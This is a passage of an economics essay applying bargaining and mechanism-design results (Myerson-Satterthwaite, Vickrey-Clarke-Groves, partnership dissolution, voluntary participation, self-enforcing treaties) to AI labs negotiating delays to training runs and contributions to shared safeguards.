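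The theorem also assumes that costs and values can fall anywhere within their ranges, which is less natural than it looks. Suppose instead that B's cost is either 0.1 or 0.4, and the delay is worth either 0 or 0.3 to A. The ranges still overlap, but a fixed price of 0.2 is efficient, because a deal is worthwhile only if the cost is 0.1 and the value is 0.3, and both labs would then accept that price. Myerson and Satterthwaite give this example with larger numbers, and point out that even a tiny probability spread over the values in between makes full efficiency impossible again.

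Because a tiny probability can change the theorem's result, that result is a poor guide to how much is at stake. If the intermediate values are very unlikely, the fixed price rarely fails. The same is true when the ranges barely overlap. Suppose c is between 0 and 1 and v is between 0.9 and 1.9. The theorem rules out full efficiency, but a fixed price of 1 captures about 95 percent of the surplus. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) gives a more general guarantee that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, private information need not destroy more than half of the possible gains. For anyone judging a real agreement, how far the plausible ranges overlap matters more than whether they overlap at all. Studies of real markets, discussed later, give a better idea of the usual loss.

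Finally, payoffs may not be linear in money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) assumes instead that the thing for sale is a normal good, one that people will pay more for as they get richer. It finds that efficient trade is then possible if private information doesn't affect the parties' payoffs too strongly. Companies that care mainly about profit are close to the linear case. Governments and safety charities may not be, so it is less certain that the theorem applies to their deals. Some deliberate arrangements, such as dividing the default right between the parties before they negotiate, can also make efficient trade possible.

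### Hidden information favours the default

With full information, B waited whichever lab held the default right, but with hidden information the outcome can depend on which lab holds it. If B holds the right, it waits only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Suppose instead that A may block the training run and B has to buy permission to start. The labs again use sealed bids, with their roles reversed, so B starts only if c exceeds v by at least 1/4.

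The labs stay with the default whenever c and v are within 1/4 of each other, which happens 44 percent of the time. For example, if c = 0.3 and v = 0.5, B trains now if it holds the right and waits if A holds it. Across all possible pairs of c and v, B waits 28 percent of the time when it holds the right and 72 percent when A does, compared with an efficient rate of 50 percent. The outcome is therefore inefficient and depends on who holds the right, so both claims attributed to Coase fail here.

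All this treats the delay as all or nothing, but the labs could also negotiate over its length. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extend the theorem to quantities of this kind. Let x be the fraction of the six months that B waits. In the case they work out in most detail, the benefit to A is v(2x − x²), so the first weeks help most, and the cost to B is cx², so the last weeks hurt most. A full six months is still worth v and still costs c. The total gain is largest at

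x = v / (v + c).

For v = 0.5 and c = 0.3, this is 0.625, or 3.75 months. The surplus is then about 0.31, compared with 0.2 for the full six months.

With v and c private and uniform between 0 and 1, no voluntary and balanced mechanism always produces this length. On average, the labs end up too close to what would have happened without a deal. When that default is no delay, the average delay in every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure is shorter than the efficient average of three months. In the most efficient procedure, the delay is sometimes too short but never too long, whatever the values of v and c. If A holds the right to block, the default is the full six months, and the average delay is too long.

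The reason is much the same as in the double auction. A understates what the delay is worth in order to pay less, and B overstates its loss from the delay in order to be paid more. Both misstatements favor a smaller change from the default.

The problem is milder when the length can be adjusted. By McKelvey and Page's formula, full efficiency then requires a subsidy of about 0.10, compared with an expected surplus of about 0.30. In the all-or-nothing case, the subsidy was as large as the surplus. Negotiating over the number of months therefore seems better than negotiating over a single yes or no, unless A needs the whole six months for one indivisible test.

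The exact results depend on uniform probabilities and, for the claim about every equilibrium, on those particular curves. The direction of the bias is probably more general, and McKelvey and Page also found it in a laboratory experiment. It implies that where developers may start whenever they like, a voluntary deal between parties with private information will tend to include less delay than the same parties would have chosen if they had shared all their information.

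### When one lab's evidence matters to the other

The analysis so far assumes private values. A might want to know c, but learning it would not change what the delay is worth to A. This assumption is reasonable for B's salaries and cloud bills, but it is wrong if B has test results showing that the new model could be dangerous to everyone.

*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) studies cases like this, where one party's information affects another's payoff. Unlike the 1983 theorem, its impossibility result doesn't require budget balance or voluntary participation. If a party's private information has more than one dimension, efficiency is impossible except by coincidence, even when the parties can have as much outside money as they like and nobody can refuse to take part.

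Suppose B privately knows both k, the business it would lose by waiting, and s, the harm that an early start would do to each lab through a danger they share. Waiting spares B the harm, so its net loss from waiting is k − s. Suppose also that A would gain from a delay only by avoiding the same harm. The labs together then gain 2s − k if B waits.

If k = 0.3 and s = 0.1, B's net cost is 0.2, and waiting would leave the labs 0.1 worse off in total. If k = 0.5 and s = 0.3, B's net cost is again 0.2, but waiting would leave them 0.1 better off. B should therefore wait only in the second case, but its preferences are the same in both, so it will accept the same offers and make whichever report pays better. A payment of exactly 0.2 would leave B indifferent and perhaps willing to tell the truth, but the same payment would lead to the wrong decision for other combinations of k and s. A can use payments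 to find out B's net cost, but the efficient decision depends on the separate values of k and s.

As Jehiel and Moldovanu put it more generally, the parties' own trade-offs between different pieces of information have to match the group's. This happens if values are private or if each piece of information affects everybody equally, and otherwise only by accident. The result holds even if one party's information affects the other only very slightly, although the loss would presumably also be slight.

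Bargaining can be efficient if B has only one secret. Suppose everyone knows that k = 0.4, and only s is hidden. Together, the labs gain from waiting when 2s is greater than 0.4, or s is above 0.2. If A offers 0.2, B accepts exactly when s is above 0.2, since its net cost is then less than 0.2. A also gains, because it avoids a harm greater than 0.2. This works because stronger evidence of danger makes B more willing to wait and also makes waiting better for the two labs combined. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that, with a single secret for each party, an efficient mechanism exists whenever a party's willingness and the combined benefit move together in this way.

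Suppose only lab B knows how capable its new model will be, and this capability, s, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A more capable model earns more, so waiting costs B s. It is also more dangerous, so waiting is worth 2s − 0.3 to lab A. The labs jointly gain from a delay whenever s is above 0.3, which is 70 percent of the time. But if A offers a price p, B accepts only when s is below p. On average, the delays A buys are worth p − 0.3 to it, which is less than it pays. A therefore offers nothing, and no delay happens at any level of capability. I think this is probably the most worrying case for labs, because the capability that makes a delay valuable to the rival also makes it expensive for the developer.

 

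The impossibility result assumes that the parties' private information is independent, which Jehiel and Moldovanu call their most restrictive assumption. Labs that study the same danger will often have similar evidence, and Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that such correlation makes some efficient mechanisms possible again. (This doesn't help in the examples above, where only B has a secret.) Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, noticed that results of this kind also assume the parties never observe what the decision was worth to them. If they can observe it, an efficient mechanism may exist. For a delay, A would have to see how much harm the wait had prevented, which is difficult when the harm is an accident that never happened.

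## Choosing a remedy for hidden information

The theorem applies only when all of its requirements hold, so dropping any one of them may make an efficient deal possible. An outsider can put in money, the labs can lose the right to refuse, or someone can change what happens if talks fail. It also matters whether the labs' secrets are related and whether a lab can prove what it knows. Each remedy has a drawback. To compare them, suppose again that v and c are private, independent and uniform between 0 and 1, that their true values are 0.5 and 0.3, and that B may start whenever it likes.

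### Outside money

The earlier subsidised arrangement, in which A pays c, B receives v and an outsider covers the difference, is the two-party case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. In general, each party reports what each possible decision is worth to it. An organiser picks the decision with the highest reported total and pays each party whatever that decision is worth to all the others combined. If the others lose overall, the party pays the amount of their loss instead. A party's own gain plus its payment then equals the gain of the whole group, so a lie that leads to a worse decision for the group also leaves the liar worse off.

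The organiser can recover some of the money by charging each party a fixed fee to take part. Segal and Whinston explain in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* that the fee can't exceed what the least eager version of that party would expect to gain. In the delay contract, an A with v = 0 and a B with c = 1 never make a deal, so they expect to gain nothing. Neither party can therefore be charged a fee, and the organiser loses 1/6 on average. If v were between 1 and 2, even the least eager A and B would each expect to gain 0.5. Two fees of 0.5 would cover the average deficit of 1, which fits the earlier finding that the theorem doesn't apply when the ranges don't overlap.

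The labs can also easily cheat the mechanism by colluding. With honest reports, they gain 0.4 between them, half of it from the outsider. Suppose they agree that A will report 1 and B will report 0. A then pays nothing, B receives 1 from the outsider, and the labs gain 0.5 + 1 − 0.3 = 1.2 between them. They would want to do this even if the delay were wasteful. A government that subsidised deals between labs in this way would have to keep them from talking to each other, even though it wants them to cooperate.

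Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that the labs generally cannot cover the deficit themselves if honesty has to be each party's best policy whatever the others report. This holds even if everyone must take part.

The delay contract shows why. To keep both parties honest, any extra charge on A, a(c), can depend only on B's report, and any extra charge on B, b(v), can depend only on A's. The two charges must add up to the deficit in every case. If v = 1 and c = 0, the deficit is 1, so a(0) + b(1) = 1. In the other three combinations of 0 and 1 the deficit is zero, so a(1) + b(0), a(0) + b(0) and a(1) + b(1) must all be zero. The first two sums require the four charges to total 1, but the last two require them to total 0, so no such charges exist.

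### Removing the right to refuse

The scheme by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet balances the budget by requiring honesty to be each party's best choice only on average. They and Kenneth Arrow published it separately in 1979. Economists call it the expected-externality mechanism because each party pays for the average effect of its report on the others instead of the actual effect.

If A reports v, B has to wait whenever its cost is below v, which costs B an average of v²/2. A pays B that amount. If B reports c, A gets the delay whenever v is above c, which is worth an average of (1 − c²)/2 to A. A pays B that amount too. All of A's payments go to B, so the budget balances.

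A does best by reporting its true value, v. If it reports r, it gets the delay with probability r and pays r²/2 for its own report, so the part of its expected payoff that depends on r is vr − r²/2. This is largest when r = v. The same calculation works for B.

However, A may not want to take part. Its payment for B's report averages 1/3, so it expects to gain v²/2 − 1/3, which is negative unless v is above about 0.82. With the true numbers, A pays 0.125 + 0.455 = 0.58 for a delay that is worth only 0.5 to it.

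B expects to gain (1 − c)²/2 + 1/6, so even a B with the highest possible cost expects to gain 1/6. If B gives that 1/6 back to A as a fixed sum, an A with v = 0 still expects to lose 1/6, the same amount that an outsider had to provide before.

A government could impose the scheme anyway. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, used this possibility to argue that government may have a role even where people are free to bargain. Maskin (1994), restating the argument in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, points out that imposing the scheme may leave one party worse off than having no agreement.

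The labs don't have to be forced to take part if they sign before they know their own numbers. Suppose B gives back 1/4 instead of 1/6. Before either lab knows its number, each expects to gain 1/12, so both should be willing to sign. Labs could therefore agree now on a rule for delaying training runs that nobody has planned yet. Maskin gives a similar reason for judging such schemes by their average results. The same parties meet repeatedly, and a party that causes harm on one occasion may suffer it on another.

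However, signing early only works if the contract still binds later. If A discovers that v = 0, it will expect to pay about $83 million for nothing and will want to leave. The scheme also needs more information than the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, because its payments depend on the probabilities of different values of v and c. The labs must therefore agree on those probabilities when they sign.

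### Changing the default

Private information is less of an obstacle under some default rights than others. Segal and Whinston show that if one lab must have the whole right, the subsidy needed for full efficiency is smallest when the right goes to whichever lab values it more on average. Giving the right to that lab is also the best choice if the labs can't negotiate at all.

It may be better to divide the right. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who jointly own something that only one of them should keep, such as a divorcing couple with a house. It finds that an efficient deal is possible as long as no partner's share is too large. In the delay contract, the parties would divide control over the starting date. Suppose that if talks fail, a lottery gives control to A with probability r and to B with probability 1 − r.

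An A with value v can expect rv without a deal. Under the efficient rule, it gets the delay with probability v. As v rises, A's expected gain from taking part changes at the rate v − r, so it falls until v reaches r and rises after that. The A that gains least from taking part is therefore the one with v = r, rather than v = 0 as before. This A is as likely to get the delay under the deal as under the lottery. On average it neither buys nor sells, so it has no reason to overstate or understate its value.

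Any other A needs an information rent of (v − r)²/2 to keep it honest. Over all values of v, this averages

[r³ + (1 − r)³] / 6.

B's rent has the same average, and the least eager B is the one with c = 1 − r. The two rents therefore add up to

[r³ + (1 − r)³] / 3 = 1/3 − r(1 − r).

Whatever r is, the efficient rule produces 1/6 more than the default on average. This surplus covers the rents if r(1 − r) is at least 1/6, which means r must be between 0.211 and 0.789. The rents fall from 1/3, twice the surplus, when B has the whole right to 1/12, half the surplus, when each lab has an even chance of control.

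Cramton and colleagues also describe an auction that reaches the efficient outcome. When the chances are even, each lab submits a bid, and the higher bidder gets control and pays the other lab the difference between the bids. In equilibrium, each lab bids half the square of its number. A bids 0.125 and B bids 0.045, so A wins, pays B 0.08, and has B wait. When the chances are uneven, the lab with the smaller chance first pays the other a fixed sum.

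As before, participation is attractive only on average. Before the bids are opened, B expects to do about 0.06 better than under the lottery, but given A's actual bid, it does 0.07 worse.

The default can be a fixed delay instead of a lottery. If the value and the cost of a delay are both proportional to its length, a rule that B must wait three months unless the labs agree otherwise has the same effect as an even chance of a six-month delay or none. Any default between about 1.3 and 4.7 months would also work. Uncertainty about how a court would rule could have the same effect, although a lawsuit uses up some of the surplus.

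If there is a lottery, the labs have to make their deal before the draw. Cramton and colleagues studied the problem because the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, planned to give out mobile-phone licences by lottery. They argued that the applicants would do better to join together beforehand and decide who should have the licence. After the draw, one applicant owns the whole licence, and no procedure for reselling it is always efficient.

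A bigger difficulty is getting from the present default to a divided one. B now has the whole right, and would lose 0.15 on average from an even lottery if c = 0.3. If A tried to buy a half share first, the theorem would apply to the purchase and the later bargaining together. So the division has to come from a law, or from an agreement the labs made before they knew their numbers.

The range from 0.211 to 0.789 also depends on v and c having the same uniform distribution. Segal and Whinston (2011) give a more general method, in which the default is a lottery with the same odds as the efficient decision. If it is efficient for B to wait in 80 percent of cases, the default should make B wait with 80 percent probability.

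Suppose A ignored its true value and reported a number at random, with the same probabilities that B assigns to A's value. B would then wait 80 percent of the time whatever A's true value was, just as under the default. Fixed sums can make A's average payment zero, so reporting at random is as good for A as the default. Honesty is at least as good as any other strategy, so an honest A does no worse than under the default. The same reasoning holds for B, and nobody needs a subsidy.

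Another remedy is a liability rule, which lets B start early if it pays A a price that a court or regulator sets in advance. In the uniform case, Segal and Whinston find that the best price is 0.5, the average value of the delay to A. With a cost of 0.3, B prefers to wait at that price. Even without negotiation, this rule captures three-quarters of the possible surplus, and the average subsidy needed to get the rest falls from 1/6 to 1/24, or about $42 million.

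This is attractive because the regulator only has to know the average harm. But Segal and Whinston prove that if the price is close to zero, even the best subsequent bargaining produces less surplus than if B could start for free.

### When the secrets are related

The labs' numbers may be correlated. If both depend on how fast the market for AI is growing, a high c will often go with a high v. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that such correlation can, in theory, eliminate information rents.

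Suppose B's cost is either high or low, and a low-cost B could gain 0.2 by claiming a high cost. A's value is high 60 percent of the time when B's cost is high, and 40 percent of the time when it is low. If B claims a high cost, it must now accept a bet in which it wins 0.4 if A reports a high value and loses 0.6 if A reports a low one.

If B's cost really is high, the bet is fair, because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6. If B lies, it has worse odds and loses 0.2 on average, which cancels the gain from lying. B is therefore honest without anyone paying it a rent.

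The size of the bets makes this impractical. If the probabilities are 51 and 49 percent instead of 60 and 40, B has to win $4.9 billion or lose $5.1 billion to get the same result, while the delay at issue costs B a few hundred million. B might go bankrupt or refuse to take the risk. Because A decides which report to make, an outsider would also have to take the other side of the bet, and A and B could still agree privately to rig it. Whoever designs the bet also has to know the probabilities almost exactly. If the true figures were 50 and 50, an honest B would lose $100 million on average.

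A more modest use of related information can still help. For instance, A could ask what similar delays have cost other companies and refuse to believe a claim far above that. This narrows the range of plausible costs, which reduces the expected loss.

### Proving the numbers

Hidden information stops being a problem if the labs can prove their numbers to each other. Suppose B can open its accounts to show what waiting would cost. If its cost is very high, B will want to open them to get a better price. A will then assume that B's cost is lower if the accounts stay closed, so B will also want to open them if it has the next-highest cost. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a lab with the lowest possible cost has nothing to gain from disclosure.

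Disclosure can fail if the proof also reveals something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over territory. The first country doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors in to confirm that it does, but they would also learn where its defences are weak. If it keeps them out and the first country thinks it is probably weak, the first will make a low offer, and a strong second country will fight. Similarly, the accounts that prove B's cost might show A how B trains its models.

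DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each party hands its decisions to a computer program that can examine the other party's program. With two parties, A and B, B's program reveals B's information only if A's program is committed to revealing A's information and carrying out a particular deal. Otherwise, B's program reveals nothing and acts in whatever way is worst for A. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that every efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium, as long as each party expects to do at least as well as it could while the others were punishing it. The outcome doesn't have to be incentive compatible, because nobody relies on unverified reports.

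In the delay contract, the programs might agree to reveal v and c, have B wait whenever v is greater than c, and set the price halfway between the two. With the true numbers, B waits and receives 0.4. They have to agree on the price rule before revealing the numbers, because once B had revealed its cost, it could expect a final offer barely above that cost.

In the simplest version, each program cooperates only with one exact counterpart, so a small difference in the code would prevent cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that runs the other program to see what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking, and a shared random signal makes them do so at the same time. A cheat can gain slightly from this, by at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game if ε is 1 percent.

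DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had the abilities these programs require. B has to show that the code it shares controls what it does, and that code may contain the information B wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the two systems in a sealed environment, where the copies can inspect each other but can report back only what both sides have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send anything else, the environment deletes its contents. But separately developed systems might be unable to understand each other's commitments.

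Even with perfect verification, the labs still have to choose a deal. Suppose A's program accepts any price up to 0.35 and B's accepts any price from 0.45 upwards. Both labs are ready to disclose and would keep their word, but no price satisfies both programs, so the delay doesn't happen. Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that parties sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Being better at making commitments doesn't solve this, and could make it worse by encouraging more threats. Clifton suggests adding fallback rules, so that two programs with incompatible demands move to a second round of bargaining instead of punishing each other.

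Companies can use a simpler version today. An auditor, or an evaluator who works inside the lab, could examine B's accounts and tell A only whether c is below an agreed price. Inspectors could do something similar for governments. The labs would then have to trust one intermediary instead of each other, which seems much easier to arrange. This works better for costs that B can document, such as cloud bills and delivery contracts, than for the business it fears losing to a rival, because that estimate is partly a guess and no auditor can verify it.

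### When a poorly informed authority does better

If none of these remedies is available, the choice is between imperfect bargaining and an order from an authority that doesn't know v or c. Farrell asks whether property rights and negotiation are still better than the reasonable alternatives when bargaining is imperfect. The delay contract gives a fairly precise answer.

Suppose c is still uniform between 0 and 1, but v is uniform between m and 1 + m, so that on average waiting is worth m more to A than it costs B. An authority that knows only these ranges can order B to wait in every case, which gives an average surplus of m. The calculation of the best voluntary procedure without outside money is the same as before, except that the gap between v and c must now average at least (1 + m)/2 among the deals that go through.

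| Average value minus average cost (m) | Best voluntary procedure | Always order the delay | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| 1/2 | 0.473 | 0.500 | 0.521 |

When m is above 1/3, an order does better than any voluntary procedure, even though it sometimes forces B to wait when B shouldn't. Real bargaining is usually worse than the best procedure, so the threshold in practice is probably lower. For example, if A makes a final offer, an order is better whenever m is above about 0.23.

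Klibanoff and Poitevin (2022), in *A theory of (de)centralization*, reach a similar conclusion in a different model. One town runs a project that harms its neighbour, and each town knows only its own benefit or harm. The towns can bargain, or a central authority can choose the size of the project after the towns lobby it. The authority can't commit to its promises, and payments have a small social cost, so it never uses payments to draw out information. Klibanoff and Poitevin find that the authority does better than every form of bargaining they consider only if the harm to the neighbour is large and the towns' characteristics don't vary much. In those cases, it should choose the same size whatever the towns say.

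This comparison assumes that the authority means well and is right about the averages. If the authority believes m is 1/2 when it is really −1/2, its order makes the labs 0.5 worse off on average. Voluntary bargaining at least lets each lab refuse a deal it expects to lose from.

Maskin accepts that bargaining in Farrell's example is inefficient, but blames monopoly power. A lone buyer offers less than a delay is worth because the seller has no other buyer, and this would happen with ordinary goods too. With many buyers and sellers, no one can move the price much, so there is little reason to bluff. Cramton and colleagues cite a calculation by Thomas Gresik and Mark Satterthwaite in which just six traders on each side achieve 99.3 percent of the possible gains. This doesn't help A much, because A needs a delay from the particular lab that is about to start, and a delay from a weaker competitor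 is a poor substitute.

For a real agreement, the choice of remedy depends mostly on what the parties can verify and on when they start talking:

| Situation | Remedy to consider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records can prove most of the cost | An auditor who reports only what the deal needs | Some costs are guesses |
| Nobody yet knows who will want to delay whom | A payment rule signed in advance | Someone will later want to leave |
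| A law or treaty is about to set the default | A divided right, or a fixed price for going ahead | The current holder of the right will object |
| An outsider benefits and has money | A subsidy | The parties can collude to inflate it |
| The delay is almost certainly worth more than it costs | An order | The authority may be wrong about the averages |

The table omits bets on correlated information because they would rarely be practical. The remedies can be combined. For example, an auditor might narrow the range of possible costs enough for a regulator to set a sensible price for starting early, and the labs could then bargain over any remaining inefficiency.

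## Testing for many parties: free riding, holdouts and unstable coalitions

So far the bargaining has been between two labs. Adding parties can make an efficient deal easier or harder to reach, depending on whether each party is buying something for itself or all of them are contributing to the same thing.

As Maskin explained, more traders make an ordinary market more efficient because each has little influence on the price and so little to gain by bluffing. Suppose equal numbers of buyers and sellers submit sealed bids for identical items, and a single price clears the market. Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams proved in 1994 that misstatements then shrink at least in proportion to the number of traders, and the share of the gains that is lost shrinks at least in proportion to the square of that number. By that rule, doubling the number of traders halves the misstatements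 and cuts the lost share to a quarter. The loss falls faster because fewer good deals fail and those that fail are worth less.

This is useful to a lab buying chips, but not to labs bargaining over something that everybody gets or nobody does, such as a safeguard that protects every lab regardless of who paid for it.

### Paying for a shared safeguard

Suppose a group can go ahead with a project only if every member agrees, and only each member knows what the project is worth to it. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves that if the members' values are independent, the probability that they go ahead with an efficient project falls towards zero as the group grows.

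For example, suppose each lab's value for the safeguard, v, is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the safeguard costs 0.25 per lab. The average value is 0.5, twice the cost. With ten labs, the safeguard is worth building 99.8 percent of the time.

The labs' information rents limit how much they can contribute. Let Q(v) be the probability that the safeguard goes ahead if a lab reports v. By the same reasoning as in the delay contract, a lab with value v must expect to gain at least

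∫ from 0 to v of Q(t) dt.

Over all values, this rent averages the same as (1 − v)Q(v). The lab's benefit from the safeguard averages the same as vQ(v). What is left for it to contribute is therefore at most the average of

(2v − 1) Q(v).

In a large group, Q(v) hardly depends on v, because one lab's report almost never changes the decision. Since the average of 2v − 1 is zero, the average contribution tends to zero as the group grows, while the cost stays at 0.25. A lab with a value of 0.9 could report 0, pay nothing and get the safeguard almost as often, so it will report truthfully only if it is charged almost nothing.

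The labs can still build the safeguard when their values are unusually high. To cover the cost, their values must average at least 0.625 across the cases where they build it, since 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25. Under the best voluntary procedure, ten labs build the safeguard about 21 percent of the time, and a hundred labs build it about once in 60,000 cases.

This happens even though every lab has a veto, so none can refuse and still get the safeguard. An authority that can tax could instead charge each of the ten labs 0.25 and build the safeguard without asking anyone. This would be the right decision 99.8 percent of the time, although about a quarter of the labs would pay more than the safeguard is worth to them. Adding labs makes the average value they place on the safeguard more predictable, which helps the authority, but it also makes a bargained agreement harder to reach.

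It also helps if the builders can keep out anyone who doesn't pay. With a fee of 0.5, half the labs would join, and the fees would average 0.25 across all labs, just enough to cover the cost. That captures half of the possible surplus. The rest is lost because the excluded labs go without a safeguard they could have used at no extra cost.

### Staying away from the table

A shared good can go unprovided even when everyone has full information and negotiating is free. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that if a deal is voluntary, parties first decide whether to join the talks, and only those who join then bargain efficiently with each other.

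Take three labs, a safeguard worth 1 to each, and a total cost of 1.5, which the labs that join will split equally.

| Labs that join | Is the safeguard built? | Gain to each that joins | Gain to each that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.5 | – |

If all three labs plan to join, any one of them can raise its gain from 0.5 to 1 by staying away, so full participation isn't an equilibrium. It is an equilibrium for exactly two labs to join, because if either left, the safeguard would fail and that lab would lose its gain of 0.25. This outcome is efficient, but any of three pairs could join, and every lab would prefer to be the one left out. It is also an equilibrium for no lab to join, since a single lab won't pay 1.5 for something worth 1 to it.

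If nothing distinguishes the labs, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which they all behave alike. Suppose each joins with probability p. A lab that joins then expects

0.5p² + 0.25 × 2p(1 − p) = p/2,

and a lab that stays out expects p², the chance that both others join. The two are equal when p = 1/2. The safeguard then goes ahead only half the time, which wastes half of the possible surplus of 1.5.

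The problem is much worse in larger groups. With six labs and a cost of 3, at least four have to join, because three would only break even. In the equilibrium where all the labs behave alike, they build the safeguard 22 percent of the time. With twelve labs and a cost of 6, they build it about 0.3 percent of the time, though it is still worth twice what it costs.

Dixit and Olson also find that the efficient equilibrium in their model doesn't survive even very small transaction costs. The three-lab example is slightly more robust, because a pair that expects to gain 0.25 each would still attend if attending cost 0.05. But when the labs all behave alike, that cost lowers the chance of a safeguard from 50 to 30 percent, and none of them attend if the cost exceeds 0.0625.

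*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives an example designed to avoid two possible objections to the previous one. The first is that the previous example is unfair to Coase because the builders have no right to exclude anyone. The second is that sensible people would settle on one of the efficient pairs. In the new example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family. A poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Together they should buy the good cable, for a total gain of 16, or 8 each.

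But suppose one family refuses to contribute, and everyone expects it to buy access later for half of what access is worth. The other family will then choose the poor cable over the good one, because the poor cable leaves it with 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 and the good one leaves it with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4. The family that refused gets 10, which is more than 8. Together the families lose only 1 of the possible 16, but if both refuse and neither gives in, they lose all 16.

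This example assumes that a family can shut itself off from offers without making one of its own, which Ellingsen and Paltseva admit is debatable. When they modelled the negotiation over contracts more fully, two parties always reached an efficient outcome. But *Confining the Coase Theorem* finds that if there are more than two parties and participation is voluntary, then in some situations every equilibrium that meets its consistency requirement is inefficient. So the delay contract between A and B avoids this problem, but an agreement among three or more labs may not.

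The outcome also depends on whether a party that stays away can join later. *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (2022) studies talks that continue over many rounds, with some chance of breaking off after each. In the equilibria it considers, everyone eventually joins unless the talks break off first. This is more encouraging than Dixit and Olson's result, where parties have only one chance to join, but it is less useful for a training run that starts next month, because the parties may not all join in time.

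### Treaties and partial coalitions

Countries that negotiate over pollution face the same choice as the three labs. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many countries would sign a treaty if no court could force them to. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, after the other members adjust what they do.

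A simplified version has 100 identical countries. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of 1, and the cut is worth b to every country, including itself. If b is less than 1, no country cuts alone. A group of k members will cut if kb is more than 1. The treaty settles at the smallest group for which cutting is worthwhile, because in any larger group a member could leave and the others would still cut.

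| Value of one country's cut to each country (b) | Members of the treaty | Gain if all 100 cut | Gain under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 3,900 | 117 |
| 0.011 | 91 | 10 | 9.1 |

With b = 0.4, the potential gain is large, but the treaty attracts only three members and achieves 3 percent of it. With b = 0.011, nearly everyone signs because each member is needed, but the potential gain is tiny. Barrett's richer model leads to the same discouraging conclusion that a self-enforcing treaty attracts many members mainly when it improves little on having no treaty.

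Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find a similar problem among companies that replace workers with AI. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving in wages. But the laid-off worker then spends less, and with N equal firms in the market, only 1/N of the lost sales fall on the firm that did it. If s is the saving per task, ℓ the lost sales and k a measure of how quickly further tasks become harder to automate, each firm on its own automates a share

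(s − ℓ/N) / k

of its tasks, while the share that would maximise their combined profits is (s − ℓ)/k. A coalition of M firms takes account of its members' losses but not of anyone else's, so its members choose (s − Mℓ/N)/k. This reaches the best level only when M = N.

In one plotted case with seven firms, each automates 65 percent of its tasks, though 35 percent would be best for all seven. A coalition of four would cut its rate to 50 percent. If all seven agreed on 35 percent and one then left, the other six would raise their rate to 40 percent. The firm that left would return to 65 percent and gain about 50 percent more from automation than it had inside the coalition. By Barrett's test, the largest coalition that no member would want to leave has three firms, and it secures about a quarter of the profits that full cooperation would add.

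Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why the full coalition can't last. Each firm gains by automating more, no matter what the others do. The damage is spread across so many firms that no pair has much to negotiate about. Firms can't see how much their rivals automate. And automation is hard to reverse, so punishing a firm later for cheating doesn't undo the harm. They conclude that the basic obstacle is incentives rather than transaction costs, and they recommend a tax on automation.

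That conclusion is a little too strong as a criticism of Coase, since he assumed that promises bind. If the contract could be enforced and compliance checked, most of these reasons would matter much less, though getting all seven to sign would still be a problem. The result also comes only from a model, with identical firms in one industry and displaced workers who recover less than they lost. But the formula for partial coalitions applies to other races too. For example, American AI developers in an agreement that left out Chinese ones would take account of only part of the harm.

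### Penalties and minimum participation

Ronald Mitchell's database lists 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements from 1800 to 2018, counting amendments and protocols. Many require little of their members, as Barrett's model predicts. Nearly every country joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, for example, which lets each one set its own target. A treaty that required a lot and still attracted every country is a harder test of the model.

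The best candidate is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. The protocol bans trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out became more costly as more countries joined and outsiders had fewer trading partners left. From 1990, a fund also paid poorer countries' costs of switching.

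In the three-lab example, a penalty works the same way. When two labs have joined, the third saves 0.5 by staying out, so any penalty above 0.5 makes it join. The members must also be willing to impose the penalty, which is more likely if doing so causes them little harm.

The protocol doesn't refute Barrett, because a trade ban changes the payoffs that his result depends on, and he has argued that the ban was important to the protocol's success. The protocol is also an unusually favourable case. American estimates at the time suggested that phasing out the chemicals would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did. In the simplified model, this means that b is greater than 1 and a country needs no treaty to act.

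Another device is a minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only once enough parties have signed. Suppose the three labs agree that nobody pays unless all of them join. A lab that stays out then gets 0 instead of 1, so all three sign and gain 0.5 each.

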